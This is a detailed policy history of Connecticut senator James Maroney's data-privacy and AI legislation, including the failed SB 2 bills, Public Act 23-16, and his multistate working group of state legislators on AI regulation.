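# James Maroney, Connecticut's AI bills and coordination among state legislators

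## From data privacy to rules for the state's own AI, up to 2023

James Maroney, a Democrat in the Connecticut Senate, has led the state's legislation on data privacy and artificial intelligence (AI). His comprehensive AI bill, SB 2, passed the Senate in 2024 and 2025 but died in the House of Representatives both times. A narrower bill, SB 5, became law in 2026. The approach in these bills goes back to a 2022 act on personal data, which binds companies, and a 2023 act on AI, which binds state agencies.

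Maroney represents the 14th District, which includes Milford, and first won the seat in 2018. *James Maroney*, a profile from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), lists an earlier term in the state House, service on Milford's Board of Education and a college-preparation business he founded in 1999. He came to technology law through privacy, as Senate chair of the General Law Committee, which handles consumer protection. His first privacy bill, SB 893 of 2021, failed, and he discussed its history that September in Byte Back's *A Conversation with Connecticut Senator James Maroney* (2021). A second attempt passed the next year.

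Maroney learned the subject by reading, running task forces and talking to legislators elsewhere. In CyberSound's autumn 2023 podcast *Connecticut Senators on the Cutting Edge*, he cited Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, which describes an automated system that cut people from the food-stamp rolls in Indiana and a tool for screening child-abuse calls in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Tony Hwang, a Republican senator who worked with him, recalled "hours and hours" of meetings and said they had drawn on earlier work in California and the European Union. Maroney also exchanged ideas with Robert Rodriguez, a Colorado senator who was then writing that state's privacy act. IAPP traces the later multistate group of AI legislators to those conversations.

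Connecticut's legislature, the General Assembly, meets each year in a session that ends on a fixed date. Joint committees, with one chair from each chamber, shape bills first. The Senate and the House must then both pass a bill before the session ends, and the governor may sign or veto it. If either chamber doesn't vote on a bill in time, it fails and its sponsor has to introduce a new one. A governor's opposition can therefore stop a bill without a veto. In 2024 the House never took up SB 2 after Governor Ned Lamont, also a Democrat, had made clear he would not sign it, according to Connecticut Public's *Will Connecticut finally regulate artificial intelligence?*

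### The vocabulary of the AI bills

Suppose an employer buys a program that reads résumés and ranks the applicants. The company that built the program is the *developer*. The employer, which uses it to make decisions about people, is the *deployer*. Hiring is a *consequential decision*, meaning one that seriously affects a person's access to things such as a job, housing, credit, schooling or health care. The program is a *high-risk AI system* if it makes that decision or is a substantial factor in making it. If it unlawfully marks down women, that is *algorithmic discrimination*, meaning unlawful unequal treatment or impact, on grounds such as race, sex or disability, that results from the use of an AI system. An *impact assessment* is a written review of the system's purpose, data, risks and safeguards.

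Maroney gave Connecticut Public a similar example of a hiring tool Amazon once built, which learned from a workforce of mostly male technologists and did not recommend women.

The wording changed from draft to draft. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Chen, 2024), a guide for legislators by an analyst at the legislature's research office, used "controlling factor", while the office's analysis of the 2025 bill, *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (Connecticut Office of Legislative Research, 2025), used "substantial factor". The second phrase should cover more systems. If a recruiter reads only the top twenty names on a ranked list, the ranking arguably does not control the choice, because the recruiter still makes it, but it is hard to deny that the ranking was a substantial factor. The committee draft of 2024 SB 2, *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (Connecticut General Assembly,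 2024), defined algorithmic discrimination as any condition in which a system "materially increases the risk of any unjustified differential treatment or impact". A system could therefore meet the definition before any rejected applicant came forward.

### The Connecticut Data Privacy Act of 2022

Lamont signed the privacy act on May 10, 2022, and it took effect on July 1, 2023. It made Connecticut the fifth state with a comprehensive privacy law, according to DataGuidance's *Connecticut* (2024). The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Personal Data Privacy and Online Monitoring* (2022) applied to businesses that had handled the personal data of at least 100,000 residents in the previous year, not counting data used only to complete a payment. The threshold fell to 25,000 residents for a business that earned more than a quarter of its gross revenue from selling personal data.

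Residents gained the right to find out whether a company holds data about them and to see it, correct it, delete it and get a copy in a usable format. A company has 45 days to respond, can extend this once by another 45 days, and must offer an appeal if it refuses. Residents may also opt out of targeted advertising, the sale of their data, and profiling used for certain automated decisions.

The act's provision closest to AI is the right to opt out of profiling, which it defined as automated processing that evaluates or predicts things about a person, such as economic situation, health, reliability or behavior. Residents could opt out of profiling used for "solely automated decisions" with legal or similarly significant effects. The act listed these as decisions to provide or deny financial or lending services, housing, insurance, education, criminal justice, employment opportunities, health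 care, or essential goods and services. The later concept of a "consequential decision" appears to derive from this list.

The right gave little protection against automated decisions, though. It covered only "solely" automated decisions, so a company could avoid it by having a person approve the result. The exemptions limited the right even more. The act exempted state and local bodies, nonprofits, colleges, financial institutions under the main federal banking-privacy law and health providers under the federal health-privacy law, which are many of the institutions that make the decisions on the list. It also exempted data about job applicants when a company used it in that context. So the applicant in the résumé example could not have used the 2022 act to refuse the ranking, even though the definition included "employment opportunities".

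The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, thought the whole act had far too many loopholes. Its *State Data Privacy Act* (2024) used the Connecticut text as the base for a stricter model bill because industry so often recommended that text to other states. In 2025 the legislature amended the act to give residents access to the inferences a company draws about them and the right to learn whether it profiles them for a significant decision, according to Byte Back's *Connecticut Enacts Significant Amendments to State's Data Privacy Law* (2025).

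A company's duties depend on its role. A *controller* decides why and how to process personal data. It must collect no more than it reasonably needs for the purposes it has disclosed, keep the data secure, obtain consent before processing sensitive data such as health conditions or precise location, publish a privacy notice, and obey anti-discrimination laws. A *processor* handles data on a controller's behalf, under a contract, and must give the controller the information it needs to comply. A processor that starts setting its own purposes becomes a controller for that processing. Maroney's AI bills likewise split duties between developers and deployers. The parallel is loose, because a processor takes instructions from its controller, while a developer that sells the same résumé tool to hundreds of employers doesn't take instructions from them.

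The written assessments carried over more directly into the later bills, whose impact assessment is very nearly the same requirement applied to an AI system instead of a data-processing activity. A controller must document a data protection assessment for any processing that presents a heightened risk of harm, including profiling with a reasonably foreseeable risk of unlawful disparate impact. In it, the controller weighs the benefits of the processing against the risks to consumers that remain after safeguards. The attorney general can demand the assessment in an investigation, but the public cannot obtain it under the state's freedom of information law.

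Only the attorney general can enforce the act; residents cannot sue under it. Through the end of 2024, the attorney general had to give companies 60 days to fix any violation that could be fixed. Since then, the attorney general has been able to choose whether to offer that time. In November 2023, Maroney outlined a similar arrangement for AI in Hartford Business Journal's *Connecticut moving toward state regulation of AI use in private industry*. Companies would self-certify that they had tested their systems, without registering or reporting the results, and the attorney general would handle enforcement. He told CyberSound that a company might also have a set time to repair an error without penalty, so that it would keep looking for problems "instead of turning a blind eye to them". This design protects companies from private suits, but people wronged by an AI system would depend on the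 attorney general to take up their case.

The objections to privacy rules carried over to AI too. On a December 2025 podcast, *A Year That Felt Like a Decade* (Chilson, Frazier and colleagues, 2025), Maroney called himself an AI optimist and said the privacy debate over whether a state should lead in regulation or in innovation had returned with AI.

### Public Act 23-16: rules for state agencies

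A section of the privacy act required the chairs of the General Law Committee to convene a task force by September 2022. Its subjects included algorithmic decision-making and how to reduce bias in it. Maroney told CyberSound that his 2023 bill, SB 1103, came out of that task force, and that the legislature had created the task force before ChatGPT launched. This explains why the bill focuses on decisions about people and has little to do with chatbots.

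In 2016 Connecticut's Department of Children and Families began using a tool from a private company in Florida that compared open cases with past ones that had ended badly and gave each child a risk score. Route Fifty's *AI Is Used Widely, but Lawmakers Have Set Few Rules* (2023) reported that agencies in some states found the tool seemed to miss urgent cases and flag less serious ones, that a published study found no improvement in outcomes for children, and that Connecticut stopped using it. Yale researchers asked the department in 2021 how the tool had worked and concluded that the agency had never understood it. Haigh (2023), in *Local governments are using A.I. to send kids to magnet school*, reported that a clinic at Yale Law School also found state bodies using AI to assign pupils to magnet schools, set bail and distribute welfare benefits.

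"We're starting with the government," Maroney said in the Senate debate that May. The Senate passed SB 1103 unanimously, according to Connecticut Senate Democrats' *State Senator James Maroney Leads Passage of Bill That Regulates Artificial Intelligence* (2023), and Lamont signed it on June 7 as Public Act 23-16. The Connecticut General Assembly's draft of May 9, 2023, provided for an Artificial Intelligence Officer, and press reports described a new Office of Artificial Intelligence, but the final text, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence, Automated Decision-Making and Personal Data Privacy* (2023), has neither. It divides the work between two existing bodies, the Department of Administrative Services and the Office of Policy and Management, and gives the courts parallel duties.

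| Date | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| October 1, 2023 | State contracting agencies | Put a clause in every new contract with a business requiring it to obey the privacy act |
| December 31, 2023, then yearly | Department of Administrative Services; Judicial Department | Publish an inventory of AI systems in use |
| By February 1, 2024 | Office of Policy and Management; Judicial Department | Adopt policies on buying, using and assessing AI |
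| From February 1, 2024 | State agencies; Judicial Department | Start using no AI system without an impact assessment |
| From February 1, 2024 | Department of Administrative Services; Judicial Department | Keep assessing systems already in use |
| By February 1, 2024 | Working group | Report to the General Law Committee |

For each system, the inventory must list the name and vendor, what the system does, whether it underwent an impact assessment before use, and whether it served to "independently make, inform or materially support a conclusion, decision or judgment". The impact assessment is meant only to ensure that the system will not cause unlawful discrimination or an unlawful disparate impact. An agency also may not implement a system if the agency's head decides that it will have either effect.

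The act does not define an impact assessment any further. Maroney told CyberSound that this was deliberate and that the policies would determine who carries out the assessments and what they look like. The act also does not set a penalty or require an agency to tell people that a system helped decide their case. It relies on publicity and on one department's continuing review of the others.

None of these AI duties apply to private companies. The contract clause is the only provision that affects businesses, and it repeats obligations from the privacy act. Connecticut employers could still rank job applicants by machine after Lamont signed the bill, just as they could before.

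### The inventory and the working group

By late October 2023, officials had reviewed more than 800 of about 1,400 state applications and found five that used AI. "It's not in widespread use at the moment," Maroney told the Hartford Business Journal. The Yale clinic had described AI as spreading through state government "rapidly and largely unchecked". Both descriptions could be fair. A tool that allocates school places matters more to residents than many that correct spelling, so the number of programs is a poor measure of their effect.

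By May 2026 the State of Connecticut's *AI Inventory* listed 28 systems, all marked as having had an impact assessment. Many are ordinary office products such as Microsoft Teams, Adobe Acrobat and Grammarly. Jason Pufahl, the host of CyberSound, had predicted this in 2023, telling Maroney that vendors would add AI to their software as quickly as the state could write the list. Agencies now seek approval for each use of a tool rather than for the tool as a whole, under the procedure in the State of Connecticut's *Considering AI for Your Agency*.

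The column on decision-making is less reassuring. Only one system, the cybersecurity product CrowdStrike, has a "Yes". The "No" entries include software that grades pupils' written answers unless a teacher overrides the score, a program that rates payers from A to D by how likely they are to pay, and a tool that searches claims for fraud. Under the act, a system belongs in this column even if it only informs a judgment, and all three appear to do that. Whoever filled in the list seems to have counted only systems that decide alone. The inventory also has no entry for magnet-school assignment or welfare benefits, two of the uses that the Yale clinic had reported. (Bail is a matter for the courts, which keep a separate inventory.) The state may have stopped using those systems or may not count them as AI, but the list doesn't show which.

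Besides advising on the agencies' policies, the act's working group had to study the Biden White House's "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" and recommend how Connecticut might regulate private use of AI. Ten of its 21 members could vote. The act reserved four of the voting seats for companies that develop or use AI and their trade associations, two for academics, two for members of the Connecticut Academy of Science and Engineering, and none for consumer or civil rights groups. Maroney was one of the group's chairs.

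Maroney was already saying that rules for business would come next, and some of those they would affect pushed back while the working group was still meeting. N. Kane Bennett, a lawyer who co-chaired the state bar association's committee on generative AI, told the Hartford Business Journal that existing law already forbids discrimination, with or without AI, and asked for examples of harm that it fails to cover. He also argued that paperwork favors large firms with compliance departments. Chris DiPentima, who heads the Connecticut Business & Industry Association, worried about the cost of broad impact assessments. Nicholas Donofrio, a former IBM executive and co-chair of the working group, replied that the rules would not make it harder to do business or cost much, but gave no figures.

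Bennett's first point is right about the law but weaker in practice. A rejected applicant can hardly bring a discrimination claim over a ranking she doesn't know exists, and the child-welfare tool had shown that the body using a system may not understand it either. His point about small firms was harder to answer, and Donofrio's assurance did not answer it.

CT Mirror (2024) reported in February that the group's 255-page final report supported wider use of AI in government and business, together with rules to protect consumers. Maroney's committee held a public hearing on the first version of SB 2 on February 29. The bill contained many, but not all, of the items the group had agreed on, according to *Public, Industry Debate Sweeping AI Bill* (2024), an account of the hearing by the business association CBIA.

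## The two versions of SB 2 and why both failed, 2024 and 2025

The first version of SB 2 went further than the one the Senate voted on in April 2024. It would have required every developer of a general-purpose AI model, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products, to set policies on copyright law and describe the content used to train the model. Large companies objected to this section more than any other, and Maroney withdrew it on April 22. "I think that may be too soon," he said, according to News From The States' *CT AI bill would set standards, but Lamont remains wary*.

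Other changes made the bill stronger. The Connecticut General Assembly's committee draft had covered only systems built or modified specifically for consequential decisions, while the Senate's text covered any system that, once in use, was a substantial factor in such a decision, according to *Connecticut Senate Bill 2 Two-Pager Cheat Sheet* (Rice, 2024), written for the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a policy group. The Senate's text also gave people new rights after an adverse decision. However, the start date moved from July 2025 to February 2026, which gave companies more time.

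### A hiring company under the 2024 bill

If a Connecticut retailer with 400 employees bought a program that scores résumés and passes only the top twenty to a recruiter, the bill would have classified the program as a high-risk AI system.

The vendor, as developer, must use reasonable care to protect applicants from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. It must give the retailer documents on the program's intended use, training data, performance and possible biases, and on what the vendor did to reduce the risks. If the vendor trained the program on records of a mostly male workforce, the retailer should be able to find that out before using the program. The vendor must also publish a summary of its high-risk systems. The committee draft let developers withhold trade secrets, which could have left gaps in these documents.

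The retailer, as deployer, owes applicants the same reasonable care. It needs a risk management policy that sets out who looks for discrimination and how. It must also complete an impact assessment every year and after any substantial modification, and keep each one for at least three years. The assessment covers the program's purpose, data and performance, its discrimination risks and the steps taken to reduce them, and the plan for monitoring it in use. The retailer doesn't need the state's approval, but the attorney general can ask for the documents.

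Before the decision, the retailer must tell an applicant that the program will be a substantial factor in it and what the program is for. If the retailer turns her down, it must tell her the principal reason, the data it used and where the data came from. She can correct errors and, if technically feasible, appeal to a human reviewer. The retailer has 45 days to respond to her requests.

She couldn't have sued under the bill, because only the attorney general could enforce it. Until June 30, 2026, the retailer would have had 60 days to fix a violation. If it had met the bill's specific requirements, a court would have presumed it used reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise. It would also have had a defense if it found a problem through its own testing, fixed it and otherwise followed a recognized risk framework. None of this would have protected it from a case brought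 under existing civil rights law by the Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities, the state's civil rights agency.

Some small businesses could skip the risk policy and the impact assessment, but they still owed applicants reasonable care, notice and an appeal.

The bill would also have required companies to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system and to label AI-generated content. It would have made it a crime to spread fake intimate images of real people. It would also have banned deceptive AI-generated media likely to hurt a candidate's chances of election, with stronger penalties for people trying to reach an audience of 10,000 or more, according to Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Senator Maroney Leads Advancement of Landmark Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2024). An online academy would have taught residents to use AI. Lamont's office supported action on election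 and intimate deepfakes but was concerned about the first seven sections, which contained the rules for business.

### The defeat in 2024

The General Law Committee approved the bill unanimously on March 12, and the Judiciary Committee approved it 29 to 6 on April 22. But when the Senate passed it 24 to 12 on April 24, Democrats voted in favor and Republicans voted against.

House Speaker Matt Ritter, a Democrat, had warned Maroney that he was unlikely to call a vote unless Maroney addressed the administration's concerns. Holding the bill back could spare Lamont from explicitly threatening a veto, which he disliked doing. But after the Senate vote, Ritter wanted a clear answer. "They're gonna have to say, 'We would veto the bill,'" he said in Connecticut Public's *Senate Democrats pass AI bill over Lamont's objections*. Lamont then said he would veto it. The bill died on May 7, the day before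 the session ended, according to Pluribus News' *Connecticut AI regulation bill crumbles amid Gov's veto threat*, and Maroney promised to return with a "better bill" and a "bigger coalition".

### The 2025 version and the May cuts

The new committee text covered more companies but loosened some requirements. According to the Connecticut General Assembly's analysis, it added duties for "integrators", which build another company's AI system into their own products, and it required developers of general-purpose models to supply documentation. But it counted only unlawful discrimination, whereas the 2024 committee draft had used the word "unjustified". Companies had to notify the attorney general only if a system had discriminated against at least 1,000 consumers. An applicant could appeal only if the decision was based on inaccurate personal data.

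Under this version, an AI output was not a substantial factor if a person had "meaningfully considered" the data and had authority to change the output. The retailer might have avoided the bill's requirements by arguing that its recruiter met both conditions. The General Law Committee approved the text 17 to 4, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's *Vote Tally Sheet* (2025).

On the morning of May 14, Maroney announced a compromise that would have replaced the mandates on discrimination with an incentive. Companies that followed a recognized framework for managing AI risks would have been protected from punitive damages. This didn't win enough support either, and within hours he removed the discrimination sections, according to Pluribus News' *Conn. Senate passes revised AI bill*. The Senate passed what remained 32 to 4 shortly before midnight, with all 25 Democrats and seven of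 the 11 Republicans in favor.

| The retailer's duties | 2024, passed by Senate | 2025, committee text | 2025, passed by Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | February 2026 | October 2026 | October 2026 |
| Reasonable care against discrimination | Yes | Yes | No |
| Risk policy and impact assessment | Yes, with a small-business exception | Yes, unless the developer took them on under certain conditions | No |
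| Notice before the decision | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation and correction of data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Appeal to a person, if feasible | Yes | Only over inaccurate data | Only over inaccurate data |

A woman with an accurate résumé might score badly because the program learned to prefer men. Under the 2024 bill, she could have asked a person to review the decision, and the attorney general could have investigated whether the retailer took reasonable care. Under the amended 2025 bill, the retailer would have told her the main reason for the rejection and how far the program contributed to it, but she could not have appealed because there was no error to correct. Without the bill, she would not have had that explanation, which might have helped her bring a case under existing discrimination law.

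The amendment did close the loophole available to the retailer. According to the Connecticut General Assembly's analysis, the amended bill defined a substantial factor as one that assists in making a decision and can alter its outcome, with no exception for human involvement. A violation would have counted as an unfair trade practice, which only the attorney general could pursue. The amendment also exempted health care providers and health plans. It kept the AI academy and the intimate-image crime, and added a provision requiring employers to disclose in mass layoff notices whether AI or another technological change was a cause.

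Maroney told Pluribus News that he was "disappointed" not to have built a bigger coalition for "the important parts of the bill", but he had judged a strong bipartisan vote more important. Lamont called the changes "constructive" the next day, but the bill still failed. The Connecticut General Assembly's bill history ends on May 16, when the bill went on the House calendar. Lamont threatened a veto, and Ritter again declined to call a vote.

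### The objections and Maroney's answers

Lamont's office said in 2024 that AI was moving fast and that the state should not "stymie innovation". Daniel O'Keefe, his economic development commissioner and chief innovation officer, argued in 2025 that it was "too early" to regulate and that a state with 1% of the country's population should not be among the first. Senate Republicans made similar arguments. Minority leader Stephen Harding feared unintended consequences. Tony Hwang, who had worked with Maroney on privacy, voted no both years and said he wasn't sure what the bill would do to people.

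Maroney answered that legislators had waited too long to act on social media. He did compromise on timing, dropping the general-purpose section in 2024 and setting later start dates. He also had some evidence that the harm was already possible, citing a University of Washington study that found AI résumé-screening tools strongly favored white-sounding and male names. That is good reason to test such tools, although it doesn't show how many people in Connecticut lost a job because of one. His figures on use were less precise. Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Senator Maroney Leads Senate Passage of Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2025) put the share of companies using AI in employment decisions at 80 to 88 percent and the share of large landlords screening tenants with it at 50 to 70 percent, "depending on survey". Neither range measures how often the tools discriminate.

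Lamont also wanted Congress, or many states together, to set the rules. In 2025 he warned of "a patchwork quilt of regulations" in which Connecticut's would probably be stricter than most. His concern had some basis. CT Mirror reported a count of at least 550 AI bills in 45 states and Puerto Rico that year, though most bills never become law. The Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, also preferred national rules and pointed in 2024 to bipartisan interest in Congress. Martin Looney, the Senate's Democratic leader, said that expecting Congress to act was like asking a stone formation to get up and dance. His view proved more accurate, as a year later Republicans in the U.S. House were considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Maroney tried to avoid a patchwork by drafting similar bills with legislators in other states, which was close to the multistate effort Lamont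 said he wanted.

The governor's side also argued, as Bennett had in 2023, that existing law already forbids discrimination by AI. Lamont's alternative bill in 2025 would have made this explicit and created an investment fund and a "regulatory sandbox", a program that lets companies test products under looser rules. Consumer Reports (2025) agreed that civil rights law applies to AI but said cases are difficult to bring because the systems are a "black box". Consumer Reports had the better argument, and the notice and explanation in SB 2 would have made it somewhat easier for a rejected applicant to bring a case.

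The economic objection probably hurt the bill most. O'Keefe feared a "chilling effect" and thought companies would leave the state. According to the Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2025), a summary of the testimony, he cited past attempts to ban technologies. But SB 2 didn't ban hiring software or any other decision-making tool, so those examples are weak evidence of what it would have done. John Kissel, a Republican senator, had warned in 2024 of a "nanny state" that would make businesses with 50 or more employees report on their software. Under the bill, however, the retailer would mostly have kept its assessments in its own files until the attorney general asked for them.

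Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, estimated that compliance in Connecticut would cost about $224 million. The group opposed the bill, and its estimate applied to the text before the May cuts. The duties the Senate removed included the most expensive ones, such as risk programs and impact assessments. Hospitals objected that the definitions would cover ordinary uses of AI in care, and they got their exemption.

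Companies disagreed about the bill. Maroney said in 2024 that Microsoft and IBM supported it and that Google had moved from opposed to neutral. Matthew Wallace, who runs VRSim, a small Connecticut training company, said clear rules would "foster growth, not inhibit it". Such support undercuts the claim that regulation would drive out technology companies in general, but Microsoft's support is little evidence of whether a small employer could afford an annual assessment. The state business association, CBIA, and a regional chamber of commerce asked for a small-business exemption in 2025. They had a point, because the 2025 committee text had replaced the earlier exception for small firms with one that depended on a deal with the developer.

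CBIA's objections were less convincing after the cuts. Its *Senate Amends AI Bill, But Concerns Remain* (2025) warned that businesses might have to meet with any consumer who disagreed with a decision. The amended text required an appeal only when a decision rested on incorrect personal data, and didn't require a meeting.

### Groups that wanted a stronger bill

While Maroney was cutting the bill to satisfy Lamont, other groups wanted it strengthened. In 2024, advocates had already asked the Senate to restore a requirement that companies disclose more before using AI to make decisions about people, according to Newsday (2024). In 2025, EPIC (2025) still called the bill "a significant step", and the state's civil rights agency supported it. Several other groups would not support the committee text without changes. The state NAACP opposed it unless it was amended, because of loopholes and exemptions.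 Consumer Reports and AFT, a teachers' union, wanted people to be able to sue. The AFL-CIO, the state's labor federation, wanted the state to bargain with its employees' unions over the use of AI.

The American Civil Liberties Union of Connecticut argued that a company could complete an impact assessment, find discrimination and do nothing about it. This is not quite right, since the committee text also imposed a duty of reasonable care. But a company that met the bill's other requirements would have been presumed to have taken such care, so much depended on whether the attorney general investigated beyond the company's documents. The Connecticut Council on Freedom of Information objected to the 1,000-consumer threshold. Under that threshold, a retailer in the hiring example that rejected 600 women because of a biased score would not have had to notify anyone.

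All of these objections were to a stronger version of the bill than the one that passed. Gary Winfield, a Democratic senator and member of the Black and Puerto Rican Caucus, voted for the amended bill but said it had "a glaring hole in it" where the discrimination provisions had been. By then Maroney had given up the part of the bill that mattered most to its supporters, and Lamont still had not promised to sign it.

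### What passed in 2025

Parts of the bill became law through other legislation. The state budget authorized $500,000 for the online AI academy and $100,000 for AI training at Boys and Girls Clubs, CT Mirror reported. Spreading synthetic intimate images of a person without consent became a crime on October 1, 2025. SB 1484, a separate bill against algorithmic discrimination at work, passed the Judiciary Committee but went no further.

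The rules for business passed as amendments to the state's privacy act. Lamont signed them as Public Act 25-113 on June 25, 2025, according to BCLP's *Connecticut Quietly Adds AI Disclosure Mandate to Consumer Privacy Law* (2025). Companies under the privacy act must disclose whether they collect, use or sell personal data to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The amendments also require impact assessments for profiling used in significant decisions about people, according to Inside Privacy's *Connecticut Legislature Amends Its Privacy Statute*. The changes took effect in July 2026.

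The act also extended the right to opt out of profiling from "solely" automated decisions to "any" automated decisions with serious effects, according to a law firm's analysis quoted by PYMNTS. People can also question the result of some of these decisions. Lamont had accepted impact assessments and a right to challenge decisions in a privacy law within weeks of blocking SB 2. Unlike the 2024 bill, the act did not create a general duty of care against algorithmic discrimination. The original privacy act had also exempted data about job applicants, so the new act might not help the woman whose résumé the retailer's program had marked down.

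## Coordination among state legislators and the case against federal preemption, 2022 to 2026

Lamont wanted many states to act together, and Maroney had been organizing such an effort since before he introduced SB 2. His Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group brought together state lawmakers of both parties to learn about AI and agree on common definitions, so that companies would face similar rules in different states. From 2025 its members also had to contend with President Trump's support for federal preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law.

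### How the working group began and worked

Members of the multistate AI working group say they have worked together since 2022. In May 2023, Maroney first spoke publicly of convening a group on AI, according to Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers*. The organizers announced the group that August at a national summit in Indianapolis and said they wanted legislation with unified language, according to Axios' *State lawmakers want tougher regulation of AI technology* (2023).

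More than 60 legislators from nearly 30 states signed up for the first round of meetings. They planned to meet online every other week, starting on September 14 with an overview of generative AI and its uses, according to Pluribus News' *AI spurs huddle of lawmakers from more than half of states*. The group had more than 90 members by early October and over 200, from more than 45 states, a year later.

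Maroney said the fight over data privacy had taught legislators to start earlier. Technology companies had told them "loud and clear" that they disliked a patchwork of state laws. Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican who had sponsored Texas's privacy act, told Pluribus News in October 2023 that he had "zero faith" that the federal government would do anything on AI before his legislature met in 2025 or 2027.

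The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a policy group that published a guide to SB 2 in 2024, handled the administration. Maroney chaired the steering committee, which chose the topics. Its 11 members were seven Democratic legislators, three Republican legislators and an official from California's privacy agency, according to FPF's announcement (2024). Open sessions with outside experts alternated with closed ones, where lawmakers and their staff could talk candidly. Participants agreed not to reveal who had said what.

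The group endorsed no bills. Members could publish their own drafts, but these did not commit anyone else, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group*. In practice, the group was hard to separate from its members' bills. Bloomberg Law's *Connecticut Lawmaker Gains Prominence as States Grapple With AI* (2024) reported that Maroney wrote the 2024 version of SB 2 with the group's help. NewDEAL Leaders' *State Senator James Maroney Assembles AI Regulation Consortium* reported that he also hoped more than a dozen states would pass bills following its guidelines.

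In late 2024, 62 lawmakers from 32 states signed an open letter, which IAPP published. They agreed on three principles:

- Strong consumer privacy law should be the basis of state AI policy.
- People have a right to know when AI is making a consequential decision about them.
- Humans must be able to oversee systems that make important decisions or manage critical infrastructure.

The signers planned to release draft bills by early January 2025 and gather comments on them in online sessions. Their principles left out the duty of reasonable care and the impact assessments that had caused Maroney so much trouble in Connecticut. This probably made the letter easier to sign, but legislators could support all three principles and still disagree about the main parts of SB 2.

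### Colorado, Virginia and Texas

Robert Rodriguez, the Colorado senator who had traded ideas with Maroney on privacy, got a comprehensive AI law passed in 2024. Pluribus News reported that Maroney's failed bill was the model for it. The two men had worked together long enough that they may well have influenced each other.

The Colorado act, like SB 2, covered high-risk AI systems and divided duties between developers and deployers. Both groups had to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, and people were to receive notice when a system contributed to a decision against them. The act was to take effect in February 2026, the same date as in the Senate's 2024 text of SB 2. If both had taken effect, a retailer that used AI to rank job applicants would have owed them much the same duty of care in Colorado and Connecticut.

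Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the act but worried that it would drive technology companies away. He asked Congress for a national law that would preempt the states, according to the National Law Review's *States Shifting Focus on AI and Automated Decision-Making* (2025). On April 28, 2025, Rodriguez and Representative Brianna Titone proposed amendments to weaken their own act. The amendments would have dropped the duty of reasonable care and covered only discrimination already illegal under other laws. They would also have added a defense for inadvertent violations affecting fewer than 100,000 consumers and given small businesses until 2028 or 2029 to meet some requirements. Sixteen days later, Maroney removed the duty of care from SB 2.

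Colorado replaced the act in 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI and the U.S. Justice Department had both sued over it, but no court had ruled when Polis signed the new law on May 14, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The replacement relies mainly on notice. EPIC, the privacy group that had called SB 2 a significant step, said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements." An applicant may still learn that AI played a part in her rejection, but companies have fewer duties to check whether the system treats people fairly. The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but they can't be the only cause, since the sponsors had tried to drop the duty of care a year earlier.

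Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill, HB 2094, which drew on Colorado's act and, according to the National Law Review, on a model bill from the working group. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it in March 2025, saying it put "an especially onerous burden on smaller firms and startups" without large legal departments.

Some consumer advocates were relieved by the veto. The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA State AI & Privacy Update #5* (2025) called the bill "extremely weak" and said it would have set a dangerous standard for other states. Consumer groups objected in particular that bills in several states waived requirements when a human had reviewed the result, much as the 2025 committee text of SB 2 did.

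In Texas, Capriglione introduced a much-reduced version of his bill on March 14, 2025, shifting its focus from companies to government. It became law that year. Maroney described the law to Chilson and colleagues as a list of prohibited uses plus a regulatory sandbox, the kind of program Lamont had wanted for Connecticut.

### The dispute over the group's convener

As these bills advanced, opponents of state AI regulation began scrutinizing FPF. On January 24, 2025, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, asked FPF's chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, on social media about FPF's role in promoting the legislation. Polonetsky called FPF a "neutral facilitator". U.S. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, accused FPF of "hiding" its work to shape AI policy while receiving federal grants, according to the R Street Institute's *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal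 grants for ‘hiding’ work*.

Polonetsky answered the critics on February 25. He said that the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) got more than 90 percent of its funding from the private sector and that its government grants paid for other work, on cross-border data flows and privacy technology. He also said that FPF had played no part in the Texas bill, which Capriglione had written with the help of a conservative group, the Texas Public Policy Foundation. He denied trying to bring European-style regulation to the states. But he feared that the controversy would damage FPF's nonpartisan reputation, and FPF withdrew from the working group in the same statement.

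The accusation of secrecy was mostly unfair. Reporters had covered the group since 2023, and FPF had published the names of the steering committee. The closed sessions did keep outsiders from seeing how members developed their ideas, but legislators often draft bills in private.

FPF's claim to neutrality was easier to question. It endorsed no bill, but it ran the meetings of a group whose members were developing bills, and Maroney joined the leadership council of its AI center in June 2024 (Connecticut Senate Democrats, *State Senator James Maroney Joins Leadership Council of Future of Privacy Forum*, 2024). An opponent of the bills might not have trusted FPF to be impartial because of these ties, though they don't show that it wrote or promoted the legislation.

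Companies were divided, as they had been over SB 2. Workday, which sells human resources software, supported the group's efforts while facing a lawsuit alleging discrimination involving its hiring tool. Thierer welcomed the Virginia veto and the Texas cuts as signs of a "more positive, pro-innovation direction in the states."

### Princeton's State AI Policy Forum

Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy started the State AI Policy Forum for state legislators, which first met on September 26, 2025. A steering committee of legislators helps choose the topics, and participants can't attribute what they hear to individuals. Attendance is by invitation, unlike the working group, which any state lawmaker could join. Kshirsagar (2025), in *The State AI Policy Forum*, described the forum's purpose as "knowledge building rather than outcomes".

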